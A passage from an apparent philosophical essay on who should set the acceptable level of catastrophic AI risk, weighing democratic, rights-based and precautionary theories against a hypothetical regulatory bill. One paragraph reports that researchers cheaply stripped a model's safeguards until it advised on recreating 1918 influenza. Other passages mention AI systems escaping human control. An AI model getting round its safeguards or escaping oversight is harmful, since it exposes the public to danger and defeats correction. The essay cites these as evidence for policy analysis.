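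Waldron's first assumption requires only reasonable fairness, so ordinary lobbying and ignorance do not defeat it. If a legislature fell below that standard, he would ask whether it could be repaired and whether the courts would do better. Giving courts the final word might even make repair harder, because legislators who expect judges to correct their mistakes may become careless.

The assumption about courts is easier to accept, but Waldron's description of good courts shows how little they could do with clause (c). Such courts wait for someone to sue, hear two opposing sides and build on their own past decisions. Before a catastrophe, there may be no victim to bring a case, and few past decisions exist. A court can say that a limit of 1 in 10,000 is too loose, but it is poorly placed to choose between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 200,000, a choice that affects many industries and most of the population.

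A general commitment to rights probably exists in the countries that now regulate frontier AI, all of which have rights documents of some kind. It's less clear that their citizens think of AI risk as a matter of rights. Waldron's final assumption, that people disagree in good faith, is more problematic. He has in mind disputes such as abortion, where people's opinions don't simply follow their interests. Some of those who give the lowest estimates of AI risk own shares in AI companies. That doesn't prove them wrong or insincere, but it is a reason to examine their evidence more closely. The dispute over AI risk is also as much about facts as rights, and a factual dispute may have an answer that specialists can find. This strengthens the case for expert advice to the legislature but adds little to the case for judicial review, because judges aren't specialists in the relevant facts either.

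### Limits that come from democracy itself

Waldron would let an ordinary majority decide every clause of the test bill, and would want a good explanation for the two-thirds rule. Other theorists who take democracy equally seriously think democracy sets some limits on majorities.

Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality*, derives majority rule and its limits from one principle, public equality, which requires law and policy to treat people as equals in ways they can see for themselves. An assembly in which everyone has an equal say treats people this way, including those who dislike its decisions. His *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* grounds liberal rights and an economic minimum in the same principle. Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, lists freedom of conscience, private pursuits and association among these rights. An assembly that took away some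 citizens' votes or their freedom of conscience would publicly treat them as inferiors and so undercut its own authority. Christiano accepts that courts may then overturn its law.

Clauses (a) to (d) mostly stay within those limits. Even a reckless figure in clause (c) would expose everyone to the danger, so it wouldn't mark any group as inferior. A clause that let companies test dangerous models only near poor towns would mark the people there as inferior. These limits seem too lenient for catastrophic risk, since a law that creates an unequal danger violates them more readily than one that creates an enormous danger. Christiano's economic minimum, like Rawls's social minimum, would require the legislature to support people who lost their jobs to AI.

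In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that rights and popular sovereignty presuppose each other, so neither comes first. Citizens cannot form independent opinions and take part in lawmaking unless the law protects their private freedom, but they can work out what equal private freedom requires only by making law together. He therefore described the basic rights in general terms and left citizens to give them definite content. One group of these rights covers living conditions, including safeguards against technological and ecological dangers, to the extent that people need them to use their other rights.

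On Habermas's account, the legislature would settle, after open debate, the figures in clauses (a), (b) and (c) and the wording of the ban in (d). But it could not refuse all protection against AI if the danger were serious enough to make citizens' other rights worthless. This duty is close to the abstract duty of protection that Michelman's approach supports, but Habermas reaches it by asking what people need to govern themselves.

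In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued that courts should oversee the political process, not its results. He compared a judge to a referee, who steps in when one team gains an unfair advantage but not because the wrong team has scored. He wanted courts to keep open the channels through which voters can change their government, and to protect minorities whom prejudice shuts out of political bargaining. Waldron accepts that his own argument fails for such minorities, though he warns that judges may share the prejudice. AI companies are a small and easily identified group, but they have money and many allies, so they would not qualify for this protection.

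Ely's approach would leave the content of clauses (a) to (d) to the vote and have judges focus on clause (e). A majority that expected to lose the next election could use a two-thirds rule to bind its successors, and a judge acting as a referee should notice that kind of unfair advantage. Ely also wanted courts to stop legislators from avoiding hard decisions by handing them to agencies, so he might have questioned the agency's power over clause (a).

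The political theorist Danielle Allen holds that political equality is part of justice as well as a fair way to decide what justice requires. In *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023) she criticises liberals, including Rawls, for treating political participation as something a society might sacrifice for other goods. If a wise agency chose a perfect figure for clause (c) without any democratic control, she would say citizens had still lost something they were owed. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* applies power-sharing liberalism, Allen's name for her approach, and recommends large public investments in personnel and in democracy itself. This recommendation is a useful addition to Waldron, because an equal vote on clause (c) is worth less when only the companies can afford people who understand it.

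Allen's view supports democratic decisions on the whole bill, including who may amend it. But it makes clause (d) especially important if self-improving AI could give a few companies lasting control over public life. A majority that lifted the ban then would give away the political equality that its own authority depends on.

### A vote of 51 to 49

Suppose a legislature of 100 members passes clause (c) by 51 votes to 49. The 49 wanted a limit of 1 in 10 million, which they think no current company could meet, and they believe the majority has gambled with everyone's lives.

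Waldron distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights the vote affects. For him, tyranny of the majority occurs only when the decision is wrong and these groups overlap, as when white legislators vote for white privilege and outvote the black legislators who oppose it. Here the 51 and their families face the same danger as the 49. The limit may well be unjust, but the majority has not singled anyone out. That would change if the 51 owned most of the shares in the AI companies, because they would take the profits while sharing the danger with the 49. People abroad and future generations also share the danger but have no vote in this legislature.

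Waldron concedes in a footnote that people should not decide some things by majority vote. Passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on which of them to throw overboard, although they may vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws. Clause (c) is a general rule, and nobody knows in advance whom a catastrophe would kill. The 49 might answer that nobody has to go overboard here, and that the majority is risking the whole boat to arrive sooner.

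Their more serious objection concerns irreversibility. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski explained that defeated parties obey election results because they expect a fair chance to win later. A catastrophe that killed everyone, or that left an AI system in control of the state, would take away that chance. The 49 can therefore complain that the majority asks them to accept defeat while endangering one of the reasons to accept it.

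This objection has special force only when everyone loses the later vote. People who die because of a bad law on speed limits or medicines also lose their later votes, yet a bare majority may surely pass such laws. Under clause (b), a catastrophe may be an accident that kills 51 people, and the legislature could meet the next morning to tighten the limit. The 49 would have a better case if they asked only for a separate and much lower limit on events that could end self-government. They would also have a better case against a bare majority that voted to lift the ban in clause (d), if they are right that self-improving systems could escape human control.

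Waldron could add that his defence of majority rule doesn't depend on later chances to reverse a decision. All 100 members had an equal say on the day of the vote, and later events can't change that. If he is right, irreversibility leaves the vote fair but makes a mistake more serious. That gives legislators a reason, based on outcomes, to take more care and demand better evidence.

Refusing to act can also have irreversible effects. Suppose the 49 had won and their limit had shut down every covered model for ten years. If one of those models would have helped researchers find a treatment five years sooner, the patients who died in the meantime could not vote later either. A strict limit in one country might also let a company in a less careful country build the most dangerous system first. If the bill had failed altogether, companies would have kept operating without any limit.

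Although delay causes deaths, it usually leaves a legislature that can end the delay, whereas extinction does not. That is a reason for more caution when a decision could prevent any later vote. It doesn't show how much more, because the two sides disagree about how likely extinction is and whether a pause at home would make it more or less likely.

If clause (c) required a supermajority of 67 votes, it would fail, and the 49 would like the resulting lack of any limit even less. A supermajority rule helps them only if the law already forbids companies to operate dangerous models and 67 votes are needed to permit it. A simpler solution is to keep majority rule but guarantee a second vote. The legislature could replace the limit of 1 in 10,000 with 1 in 10 million after two years unless a majority renews the looser limit. A catastrophe could still prevent the second vote. With eight companies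 at the limit and independent risks, the chance of a catastrophe as the bill defines it during those two years would be about 1 in 625, although most such events would leave the legislature able to vote.

### The right to rule and public acceptance

Even if the 51 had the right to pass the law, many of the 49's supporters might refuse to accept it. "Legitimacy" can mean the right to rule, the sense Waldron and the other theorists above debate, or it can mean that people believe a government has that right. Abiri (2026) uses the second sense in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defining legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully.

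Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in China, where respondents regarded government policies as more legitimate when they took a legal form. This was true even of online censorship, and even when the law came with no guarantee of rights and no independent courts. Signs of fair procedure, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. The research suggests that orderly rules can win acceptance for a government whether or not it has the right to rule. A poll showing that most people trust an AI regulator would therefore not prove that the regulator has a right to its power.

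Good performance does not guarantee acceptance either. Abiri's example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot explain why Meta should hold so much power over public speech. A company that wrote an excellent risk threshold into its own safety policy would face the same question that troubled the voter in the gallery.

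Abiri recommends that governments put AI rules in places that people already regard as authoritative, such as statutes, and explain them in forms that people know and can learn to use. Abiri also recommends giving people access to an impartial review of decisions, with deadlines and real remedies. For clause (c), this would mean putting the figure in a statute, publishing the reasons for it in plain language and letting citizens challenge an agency's finding that a company had complied. Waldron could accept all of this, as long as the review did not give a court the final word on the statute itself.

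Yet the two accounts could support different institutions. In a country whose people trust judges far more than politicians, giving courts the final word might increase acceptance, and Abiri's advice to use trusted institutions would support doing so. That trust would not change Waldron's argument about the right to rule, because trusting an official does not give people an equal say in what the official decides.

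### Could a computed recommendation replace the vote?

Hofweber and colleagues propose a system meant to win acceptance by making the reasons for a regulation visible. Separate AI agents would model the preferences of the groups a regulation affects, using what their members enter through a website or phone app. The system would then combine the preferences by a published rule and recommend a decision. If facts or values changed, it could recalculate and alert the regulator. Nobody has built such a system for regulation.

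Choosing a rule for combining preferences involves a choice of values. Hofweber and colleagues describe a town that must decide where to put several polluting power plants. Under a simple majority vote, most neighbourhoods would put all the plants in one neighbourhood. If people's preferences count in proportion to how badly the plants would affect them, the town may spread the plants out. People have to choose which rule the computer applies.

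The choice also matters for clause (c). Suppose 100 citizens rank a strict, a middle and a loose limit. Forty prefer the strict limit, then the middle one. Thirty-five prefer the loose limit, then the middle one. The other 25 prefer the middle limit, then the loose one.

| Rule for combining the rankings | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | The limits get 40, 25 and 35 votes | Strict |
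| Run-off between the top two | Loose beats strict by 60 to 40 | Loose |
| Comparison of each pair | Middle beats strict by 60 to 40 and loose by 65 to 35 | Middle |

The same stated values support all three limits. A legislature faces this difficulty too, since the order of votes on amendments can change the result, and May's theorem covers only choices between two options. But voters can vote out legislators who manipulate the order. If the system's designers chose the rule, citizens would need an equal say over the designers, which would bring back something like a vote.

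Giving more weight to the people a decision harms most would help little here. It works for power plants because some neighbourhoods suffer more than others. If a catastrophe could kill anyone, nearly everyone would get the same weight. Preferences also cannot determine how likely a catastrophe is.

Waldron would also object to replacing the vote even if the system predicted every citizen's vote correctly. A citizen who asks why others excluded her from a decision is claiming a right to take part, and an accurate model of her opinions doesn't give her that. She might also have changed her mind after hearing the debate. Habermas's account leads to a similar objection. On his account, citizens work out what their rights require by arguing with one another, and a system that combines their existing preferences omits that debate.

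Hofweber and colleagues propose a system that would advise regulators within the bounds of existing legislation, without abolishing the vote. A regulator could reject its advice, perhaps with a duty to publish the reasons. Under the test bill, the system would be most useful for clause (a), whose figures the agency may revise. It could alert the agency when a figure was out of date and show whose preferences supported a new one. If the agency then chose a figure closer to what the largest companies wanted, it would have to explain the difference publicly.

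## Protection from catastrophe as a right or as a policy choice

Theorists of democratic authority regard a reckless limit in clause (c) as mainly a bad decision, since it endangers everyone equally and marks nobody as inferior. But people may have a complaint about a danger even when they all share it. If each person has a right not to be exposed to it, a legislature that permits it wrongs all its citizens, even if the vote was fair.

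The best argument for treating protection from AI catastrophe as a fundamental principle has four premises:

1. Each person has a claim that others not kill her.
2. The claim also forbids exposing her to a serious risk of death without her consent or any compensation.
3. Companies that develop frontier AI expose everyone to such a risk.
4. A majority may not set aside claims of this kind.

If all four claims are true, a law that lets the development continue as it is would be impermissible. Hardly anyone denies that killing people wrongs them, so the dispute is about the other three.

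### When a risk violates a right

Robert Nozick gave individual rights more weight against majorities than almost any other modern philosopher. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked why a society forbids some harmful acts outright instead of allowing them whenever the offender compensates the victims. One reason is that people fear some harms even when they expect to be compensated. Someone who hears that a stranger may take her car next month and pay her fully for it doesn't spend the month in dread, but she would dread a broken arm even if the payment were generous. Paying the victims also does nothing for people who were afraid but escaped harm. Other reasons are that no payment can make up for some injuries and that the person who causes an injury may not have the money.

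These reasons apply strongly to an AI catastrophe. The dead cannot receive compensation. A company with revenue of just over $500 million, the smallest that clause (a) covers, could hardly pay for $1 billion of damage, the damage threshold in the bill's definition of a catastrophe. The company also cannot ask the victims' permission, because nobody knows in advance who they would be.

Nozick found small probabilities much harder. He asked how likely a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk is itself a violation, and considered setting a threshold for the harm's probability multiplied by its severity. But defenders of natural rights set no minimum for harms that are certain, and hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death has an expected cost of one cent, so anyone who condemns the theft on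 these grounds has no obvious reason to excuse the risk.

Nozick also compared trains and mines with a game of Russian roulette played on passers-by. If the gun has enough chambers, the game is no more dangerous to a passer-by than the railway, yet a society may permit the railway and forbid the game because the railway is worth more. Some social mechanism has to make that judgment, and Nozick could not find one in a society without a government. So even a theory built to restrain majorities seems to need a collective decision to set the number in clause (c).

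Nozick argued that when a state forbids something that only might harm others, it must compensate the people the ban disadvantages. He thought a state would owe compensation to an epileptic it barred from driving, because driving is an ordinary part of life, but not to the roulette player. Letting AI systems train their own successors is not an ordinary part of life, so on this reasoning a legislature that passed clause (d) would probably owe the companies nothing.

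Under another approach, from a research project at Stockholm University, the strength of a person's right against a risk depends partly on her own attitude to risk. This is less helpful for regulating frontier AI than it might be for a dispute between two neighbours over a bonfire, because the same model endangers both cautious and bold people, and a legislature cannot set a separate limit for each of them.

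### A right with exceptions

A right against all risk would forbid most ordinary activities. Driving through a town or heating a house there with coal slightly raises the residents' chance of death. If these activities required every resident's consent, any one resident could veto them.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, accepts this objection but keeps the right as a prima facie one, which holds unless something overrides it. He then tries to specify what can override it. A rule that permitted a risk whenever the total benefits outweighed it would let one person's profit justify another's danger. A rule that required the benefits to the exposed person to outweigh her risk would stop most traffic, since she gains nothing from a stranger's journey.

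Hansson therefore turns to exchanges of risks and benefits. If everyone may drive, each person accepts a risk from other drivers and gets to drive in return. People can also exchange different risks. You may live near a factory whose products you never buy, while someone far away lives near the factory that makes the products you buy. Yet an exchange can benefit everyone and still be unfair, as when one class does all the dangerous work and ends up barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final rule permits exposing a person to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

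This is a good answer to the objection about ordinary life. Under it, an AI company would have to justify the risk to each person, including a translator who has lost her job to AI and a farmer in a country where the company sells nothing, and could not just report that total benefits exceed total risks. A legislature could bring the industry closer to meeting the rule without making any model safer, by taxing its profits to pay for health care. Whether a catastrophic risk violates a right would then depend partly on how a society distributes income, which Rawls left mostly to ordinary politics.

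But the rule, which Hansson himself calls preliminary, is vague about what counts as the system. If it means modern technology as a whole, nearly everyone gains compared with life outside society, so almost any new danger would pass. It seems fairer to ask whether a person is better off with frontier AI added to the system than without it. Extinction also fits badly with the idea of exchange. Other people can still drive the day after a careless driver causes a crash, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would end all the exchanges that were supposed to justify the risk.

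### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether people could justify an action to each person it affects, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare complaints one person at a time and don't add small complaints together to outweigh a large one. For risky actions, they have to decide whether to measure a person's complaint ex ante, by her prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by what actually happens to her.

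*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) presents this as a dilemma. The ex post view makes most public policy hard to justify, because almost every road or bridge eventually kills someone, and that person's complaint is as strong as a complaint can be. The ex ante view permits roads and bridges but starts to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. James prefers the ex ante view.

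Johann Frick also defends the ex ante view, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), with an example about a million children who face a deadly virus. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and otherwise do nothing, so about 1,000 children would die. The second vaccine gives every child better prospects if a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is less bad than certain paralysis of a leg. Frick thinks doctors may use it. On the ex post view, each child who died would have a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

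An AI system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone would expose each person to the same risk as the riskier vaccine. But doctors giving the vaccine can be practically certain that some children will die, while by far the most likely result with the AI system is that nobody dies. This weakens the ex post case against the system, which is strongest when someone is certain to die and only the victim's identity is unknown.

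Neither view explains why it would be especially bad for everyone to die together. Suppose one technology gives each of 50 million people an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of death, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all of them. Each person's risk is the same, but only the second technology could end the society. If that difference should count, it must be for a reason other than individual complaints. Dworkin's distinction similarly made the size of a disaster look like a matter of policy.

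Suikkanen (2019) combines the two views by counting both the harms that occur and the risks that people live under. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, argues that a low probability of harm should weaken a person's complaint only when it reflects objective risk, meaning chance in the world itself, and not a lack of information. Whether a finished AI model has a flaw that would lead to disaster may already be settled, so a risk estimate of 1 in 1,000 may express little more than the testers' ignorance. On Steuwer's view, such an estimate would not weaken the complaint of the people the model endangers.

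Some philosophers doubt that legislators should use contractualism here at all. Bognar, in *Trading off lives and livelihoods*, argues against relying on it for the choices governments face in a public health emergency, where cost-benefit analysis has traditionally been central. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, points out that work on acceptable risk has neglected uncertainty about which moral theory is right. A legislator deciding on clause (c) faces that uncertainty as well as doubts about the technology.

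### Whether AI exposes everyone, and what that forbids

The premise that frontier AI exposes everyone to a serious risk is a factual claim that may be true of only some models. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a model that Meta had trained at an estimated cost of $5 million. The altered model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. The experiment is good evidence that safeguards can be weak once outsiders can retrain a model. It is much weaker evidence that people are in danger, because, as Arbel and colleagues note, instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon.

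Expert opinion doesn't settle how serious the danger is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The danger is hard to dismiss when so many researchers take it seriously, but their answers are opinions about future systems and can't be checked against past cases.

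If the premise is true of some models, a supporter of the argument can say that people may accept a risk of death for themselves but not for others, so 51 legislators cannot waive the claims of the people who voted for the other 49. This point is strong when the majority can take the risk alone, as a group of mountaineers can, but the majority cannot take the risk of frontier AI alone. If the minority won, it would also decide for others, including patients who would rather take the risk than lose a treatment.

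The claim therefore restricts a majority less than its proponents suppose. It would forbid the majority from letting companies endanger people for no public benefit, or from exposing some groups to the danger so that others can profit. It would also require legislators to have reasons they could give to each exposed person. It would require a ban on all frontier development only if the danger were so great that no such reasons existed, which again depends on probabilities. Courts in some countries recognise that the state has a legal duty to protect life, but that duty is separate from this moral claim.

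### Precaution and the worst case

The precautionary principle offers another basis for a binding limit, one that does not depend on individual rights. Its legal meaning is narrower than the popular summary, "better safe than sorry". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treaties and European law apply it when scientists have reasonable grounds to suspect a danger to health or the environment but cannot yet prove it. Governments may then act, and often should. The principle lowers the standard of proof for action but does not require governments to choose the most cautious action available.

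Maximin does, since it favours the option with the least bad worst outcome. Rawls did not recommend it for most decisions. In *A Theory of Justice* he gave three conditions under which it makes sense:

- The person has no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
- She cares little about what she could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

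Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He added that the threat must be realistic, so that a government need not prepare for every disaster someone can imagine. For AI, meeting this condition requires a plausible account of how a system could cause a catastrophe, but not an estimate of its probability.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), Cass Sunstein argues for special precautions against catastrophes, partly because people underestimate the importance of very large but unlikely losses. He also thinks politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only much later. When regulators cannot assign probabilities at all, he thinks it can be reasonable to eliminate the worst case. But he insists that they consider the precaution's drawbacks, including its expense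 and any new dangers it creates.

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin irrational because it lets a disaster determine the choice, however unlikely that disaster is. In his 1975 reply to Rawls, he imagined someone with a bad job in New York and an offer of a much better one in Chicago. She would have to fly there, and the plane might crash, so under maximin she should keep the bad job. Harsanyi wanted people to choose the option with the highest expected value, found by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results.

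Part of this objection does not apply under Rawls's conditions, because the airline passenger has good statistics and cares a great deal about the job. Harsanyi would reply that people can assign a probability to anything, even if it is only a best guess. He and Rawls also disagreed about the original position. Harsanyi gave each person an equal chance of occupying any position in society, while Rawls gave them no probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that this thought experiment helps with real risks, which are nothing like ignorance of one's own place in society.

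### A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everyone

A hypothetical country of 50 million people is deciding whether to allow a powerful AI system. Allowing it would save 100,000 lives through better medicine but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in the country. The expected loss is 50 million divided by 1,000, or 50,000 lives, which is less than the 100,000 saved, so expected value favours allowing the system. Maximin, which selects the option with the least bad worst outcome, requires the country to refuse it, because the worst outcome of refusing is 100,000 deaths and the worst outcome of allowing it is 50 million.

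| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths | Expected value | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500,000 | Stop | Stop |
| 1 in 500 | 100,000 | Tie | Stop |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | Go ahead | Stop |
| 1 in 1 million | 50 | Go ahead | Stop |

If the probability is 1 in 100, both rules require the country to stop. At 1 in a million, maximin still requires this, although the country would give up 100,000 lives to avoid an expected loss of 50. If the probability is that low and well established, Rawls's conditions for using maximin do not hold, so even he would not use it.

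The example also shows how precaution differs from individual rights. If nobody knows who will need the new medicine, each person has a 1 in 500 chance that it will save her life and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system will kill her. Going ahead improves her prospects, so she has no ex ante complaint, and the arrangement plausibly satisfies Hansson's rule. If the 100,000 all have a rare disease already, the other 49.9 million people bear the danger and gain nothing. They could object that the country is risking their lives to rescue others, though each patient could answer that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is a smaller burden than certain death.

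Hansson also objects that an expected loss is a reliable prediction only when it covers many separate events. A prediction that compulsory seat belts will cut road deaths from 400 a year to 300 is trustworthy because there are so many accidents that random variation averages out. In the gamble with the whole country, the death toll will never be 50,000, since either nobody dies or everyone does. A defender of expected value can reply that a government makes many decisions and should use one rule for them all. Hansson answers that a disaster of this size cannot average out over any number of decisions, and he seems right on this point. If the country took the same gamble every year for a century, it would have about a 1 in 10 chance of being destroyed, and if that happened there would be no later years in which to recover the loss.

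Most of the disagreement, however, is about whether anyone can know the probability. Suppose one group of experts says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 10,000. The expected-value verdict changes at 1 in 500, which lies between the two estimates. Someone who follows Harsanyi would weight each estimate by how likely that group is to be right, and should stop only if she gives the more worried group more than about a 19 per cent chance. Gardiner could reply that her estimate of that chance is as much a guess as the figures it combines, and that a country shouldn't stake its existence on whether someone wrote down 18 or 20.

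Doubt may remain even when the experts agree. Hansson observes that, for everyone else, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose they all estimate the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that their reasoning contains a serious error, in which case the true probability is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then about 1 in 91,000, or about eleven times their estimate. A legislature that wanted to use expected value would need evidence about the reliability of the experts' methods as well as their estimate.

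Even if the probability is unknown, Rawls's conditions don't clearly hold here. His second condition requires the country to care little about what it gains by going ahead, but the country does care about the 100,000 lives. The conditions would fit much better if the system only made advertising cheaper. A supporter of maximin could reply that a society can survive the loss of 100,000 people, terrible as that is, but not the loss of everyone. This seems the best defense of the rule when lives are at stake on both sides.

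### What delay costs

In the example, stopping leads to 100,000 deaths, although defenders of a ban sometimes treat it as safe. Many rights theorists would count those deaths differently from killings, because failing to save someone is usually less wrong than killing her. That reply is weaker when a government forbids a company to provide a treatment, because the government is then preventing a rescue, not just declining to attempt one.

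The calculation is different for a temporary ban. Suppose the system would save 20,000 lives a year for five years, and a two-year pause would lose 40,000 of them. If researchers used the pause to halve a risk of 1 in 1,000, they would prevent 25,000 expected deaths, fewer than the 40,000 lives lost to the delay. If they halved a risk of 1 in 100, they would prevent 250,000. If they learned nothing, the pause would only postpone the danger, and 40,000 people would die in the meantime.

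Arbel and colleagues argue that because the benefits and costs of AI are both uncertain, governments should take a precautionary approach and regulate the technology itself. Uncertainty about benefits does not obviously support that conclusion. A small chance that a system ends several major diseases is as hard to include in an average as a small chance that it causes a catastrophe. The reason for caution is that extinction is permanent, while a country can end a delay. But some patients would die during the delay, and their deaths would also be permanent, which is a reason to question this distinction.

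### A ban that ends by agreement

Clause (d) forbids AI self-improvement without human approval, however small the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes a broader prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in".

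The institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement in October 2025. The signatories included Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among them. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reports more than 133,000 signatures and says the House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026.

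The requirement of scientific consensus closely matches Rawls's condition about unreliable probabilities. A country has some reason to act on the worst case as long as experts disagree widely, but most of that reason disappears once they reach well-founded agreement. However, the Statement requires agreement that development will be safe, not just agreement about how dangerous it is. Even if every expert put the risk at 1 in 10 million, a legislature would still have to decide whether that was safe.

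In the Future of Life Institute's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the organisers complain that companies are proceeding without broad public consent. Broad consent differs from each person's consent, because if 70 per cent of the public supported superintelligence, the other 30 per cent would still face its dangers against their will. If the ban were based on an individual right, a majority could not waive that right. Rost reports that some researchers demand consent from all of humanity. But if lifting the ban required this, a single refusal would make the ban permanent, which again raises Hansson's problem of universal vetoes.

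Public support makes more sense as authorisation. The ban would rest on the principle that nobody may impose a danger of this size on everyone while its extent is unknown, and ending it would require a decision by public procedure. This would suit the voter in the gallery, who cared about who decides. She might still object to scientists having a veto over the public, because the ban would continue if most citizens wanted to go ahead but scientists remained divided.

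In the opposite case, scientists would agree that superintelligence was safe, but the public would still oppose it. The ban would continue then too, so physical safety cannot be its only justification. The institute's concerns also include economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity. Rost offers a related reason, although the paper examines a superintelligent system given authority to govern. Legislative oversight, judicial review and the power to shut a system down all assume that people can understand and assess what it does, and Rost argues that these checks would begin to fail together if its abilities far exceeded theirs. That is a reason to keep such systems under human control even if they never killed anyone, and it would justify clause (d) better than a forecast of mass death. This argument applies less to a system that only slightly improves its successor, which clause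 (d) also covers.

To work as law, the Statement would need much more detail. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, whose opinions would count or how large a majority strong support requires. Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that in the organisers' polling 64 per cent agreed with the Statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. A poll commissioned by one side is weak evidence of what voters would choose after hearing the drawbacks. A fixed date for reconsidering the ban, with a public vote and a published scientific assessment, would be easier to administer, though it would let a legislature lift the ban before scientists agreed.

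Critics had objected to precaution before the Statement appeared. Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, warned against adopting rules before anyone understands the problem or has shown that one exists. He accepted that existential risks deserve careful evaluation, and priority when the danger proves large enough, so he and the signatories disagree largely about who bears the burden of proof. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) says the principle can distort priorities, justify protectionism and stifle innovation, and recommends regulating particular applications instead. Protectionism is a fair worry about clause (a), since a large company might welcome strict rules that a new rival could not afford to meet. Regulation by application works less well against a system that could escape control during training, before it has any application.

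The signatories also have to explain how scientists could reach a consensus about a kind of system that nobody is allowed to build. The Statement would still allow researchers to study weaker systems, test methods of control and look for mathematical guarantees. But if behaviour changes greatly as systems become more capable, evidence from weaker ones may never convince most scientists. The ban would then be permanent in practice, although its supporters had presented it as conditional. A legislature could reduce this problem by stating in advance what evidence would be enough to lift the ban, and would then have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept.

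## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A legislature that allows frontier AI at all accepts some chance of disaster, whether or not the law states a figure. Clause (c) of the test bill states one as a risk threshold, a level of probability and severity of harm above which the law forbids an activity.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare such limits with two others that are easier to apply. A capability threshold requires extra safeguards once a model can do something specific, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. A computation threshold is an amount of training computation, like the one in clause (a). They would use computation only to pick out models for closer inspection, and capability to trigger safeguards because it is a better guide to danger. Danger also depends, however, on how many people want to misuse a model and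 how well society can defend itself. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, but nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably.

They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, as in clause (c). Analysts trace the steps from a model's answers to a deadly outbreak and estimate that a model able to guide novices would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing one each year, five times the limit. Safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten would reduce this to 1 in 20,000. The company can then adopt a simple rule not to release a model with this capability without these safeguards. Its staff can test for the capability far more easily than they can measure a probability. But the rule still depends on the limit of 1 in 10,000, which someone had to choose.

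In 2024, according to Koessler and colleagues, companies mostly did not define how much risk was acceptable. They asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, but not how likely the harm was or how likely it would have to be before they stopped. Each release still meant accepting some level of risk, which the company had not stated.

### The estimate and the judgment

Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found the analysis of technological risk, held roughly that engineers should estimate the risk and the public should judge how much of it is tolerable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that he thought a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. He regarded giving experts the decision as a sign of an autocratic society.

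The division is hard to maintain because analysts make choices that are not purely factual when they estimate risk. Suppose a company's analysts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 20,000, but their evidence is limited and the upper end of their range is 1 in 4,000. The company is at half the limit in clause (c) if the regulator uses the central estimate, but at two and a half times the limit if it uses the upper end. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods as options. The right one depends on how much worse it is to approve a dangerous model than to block a safe one, which statistics cannot settle.

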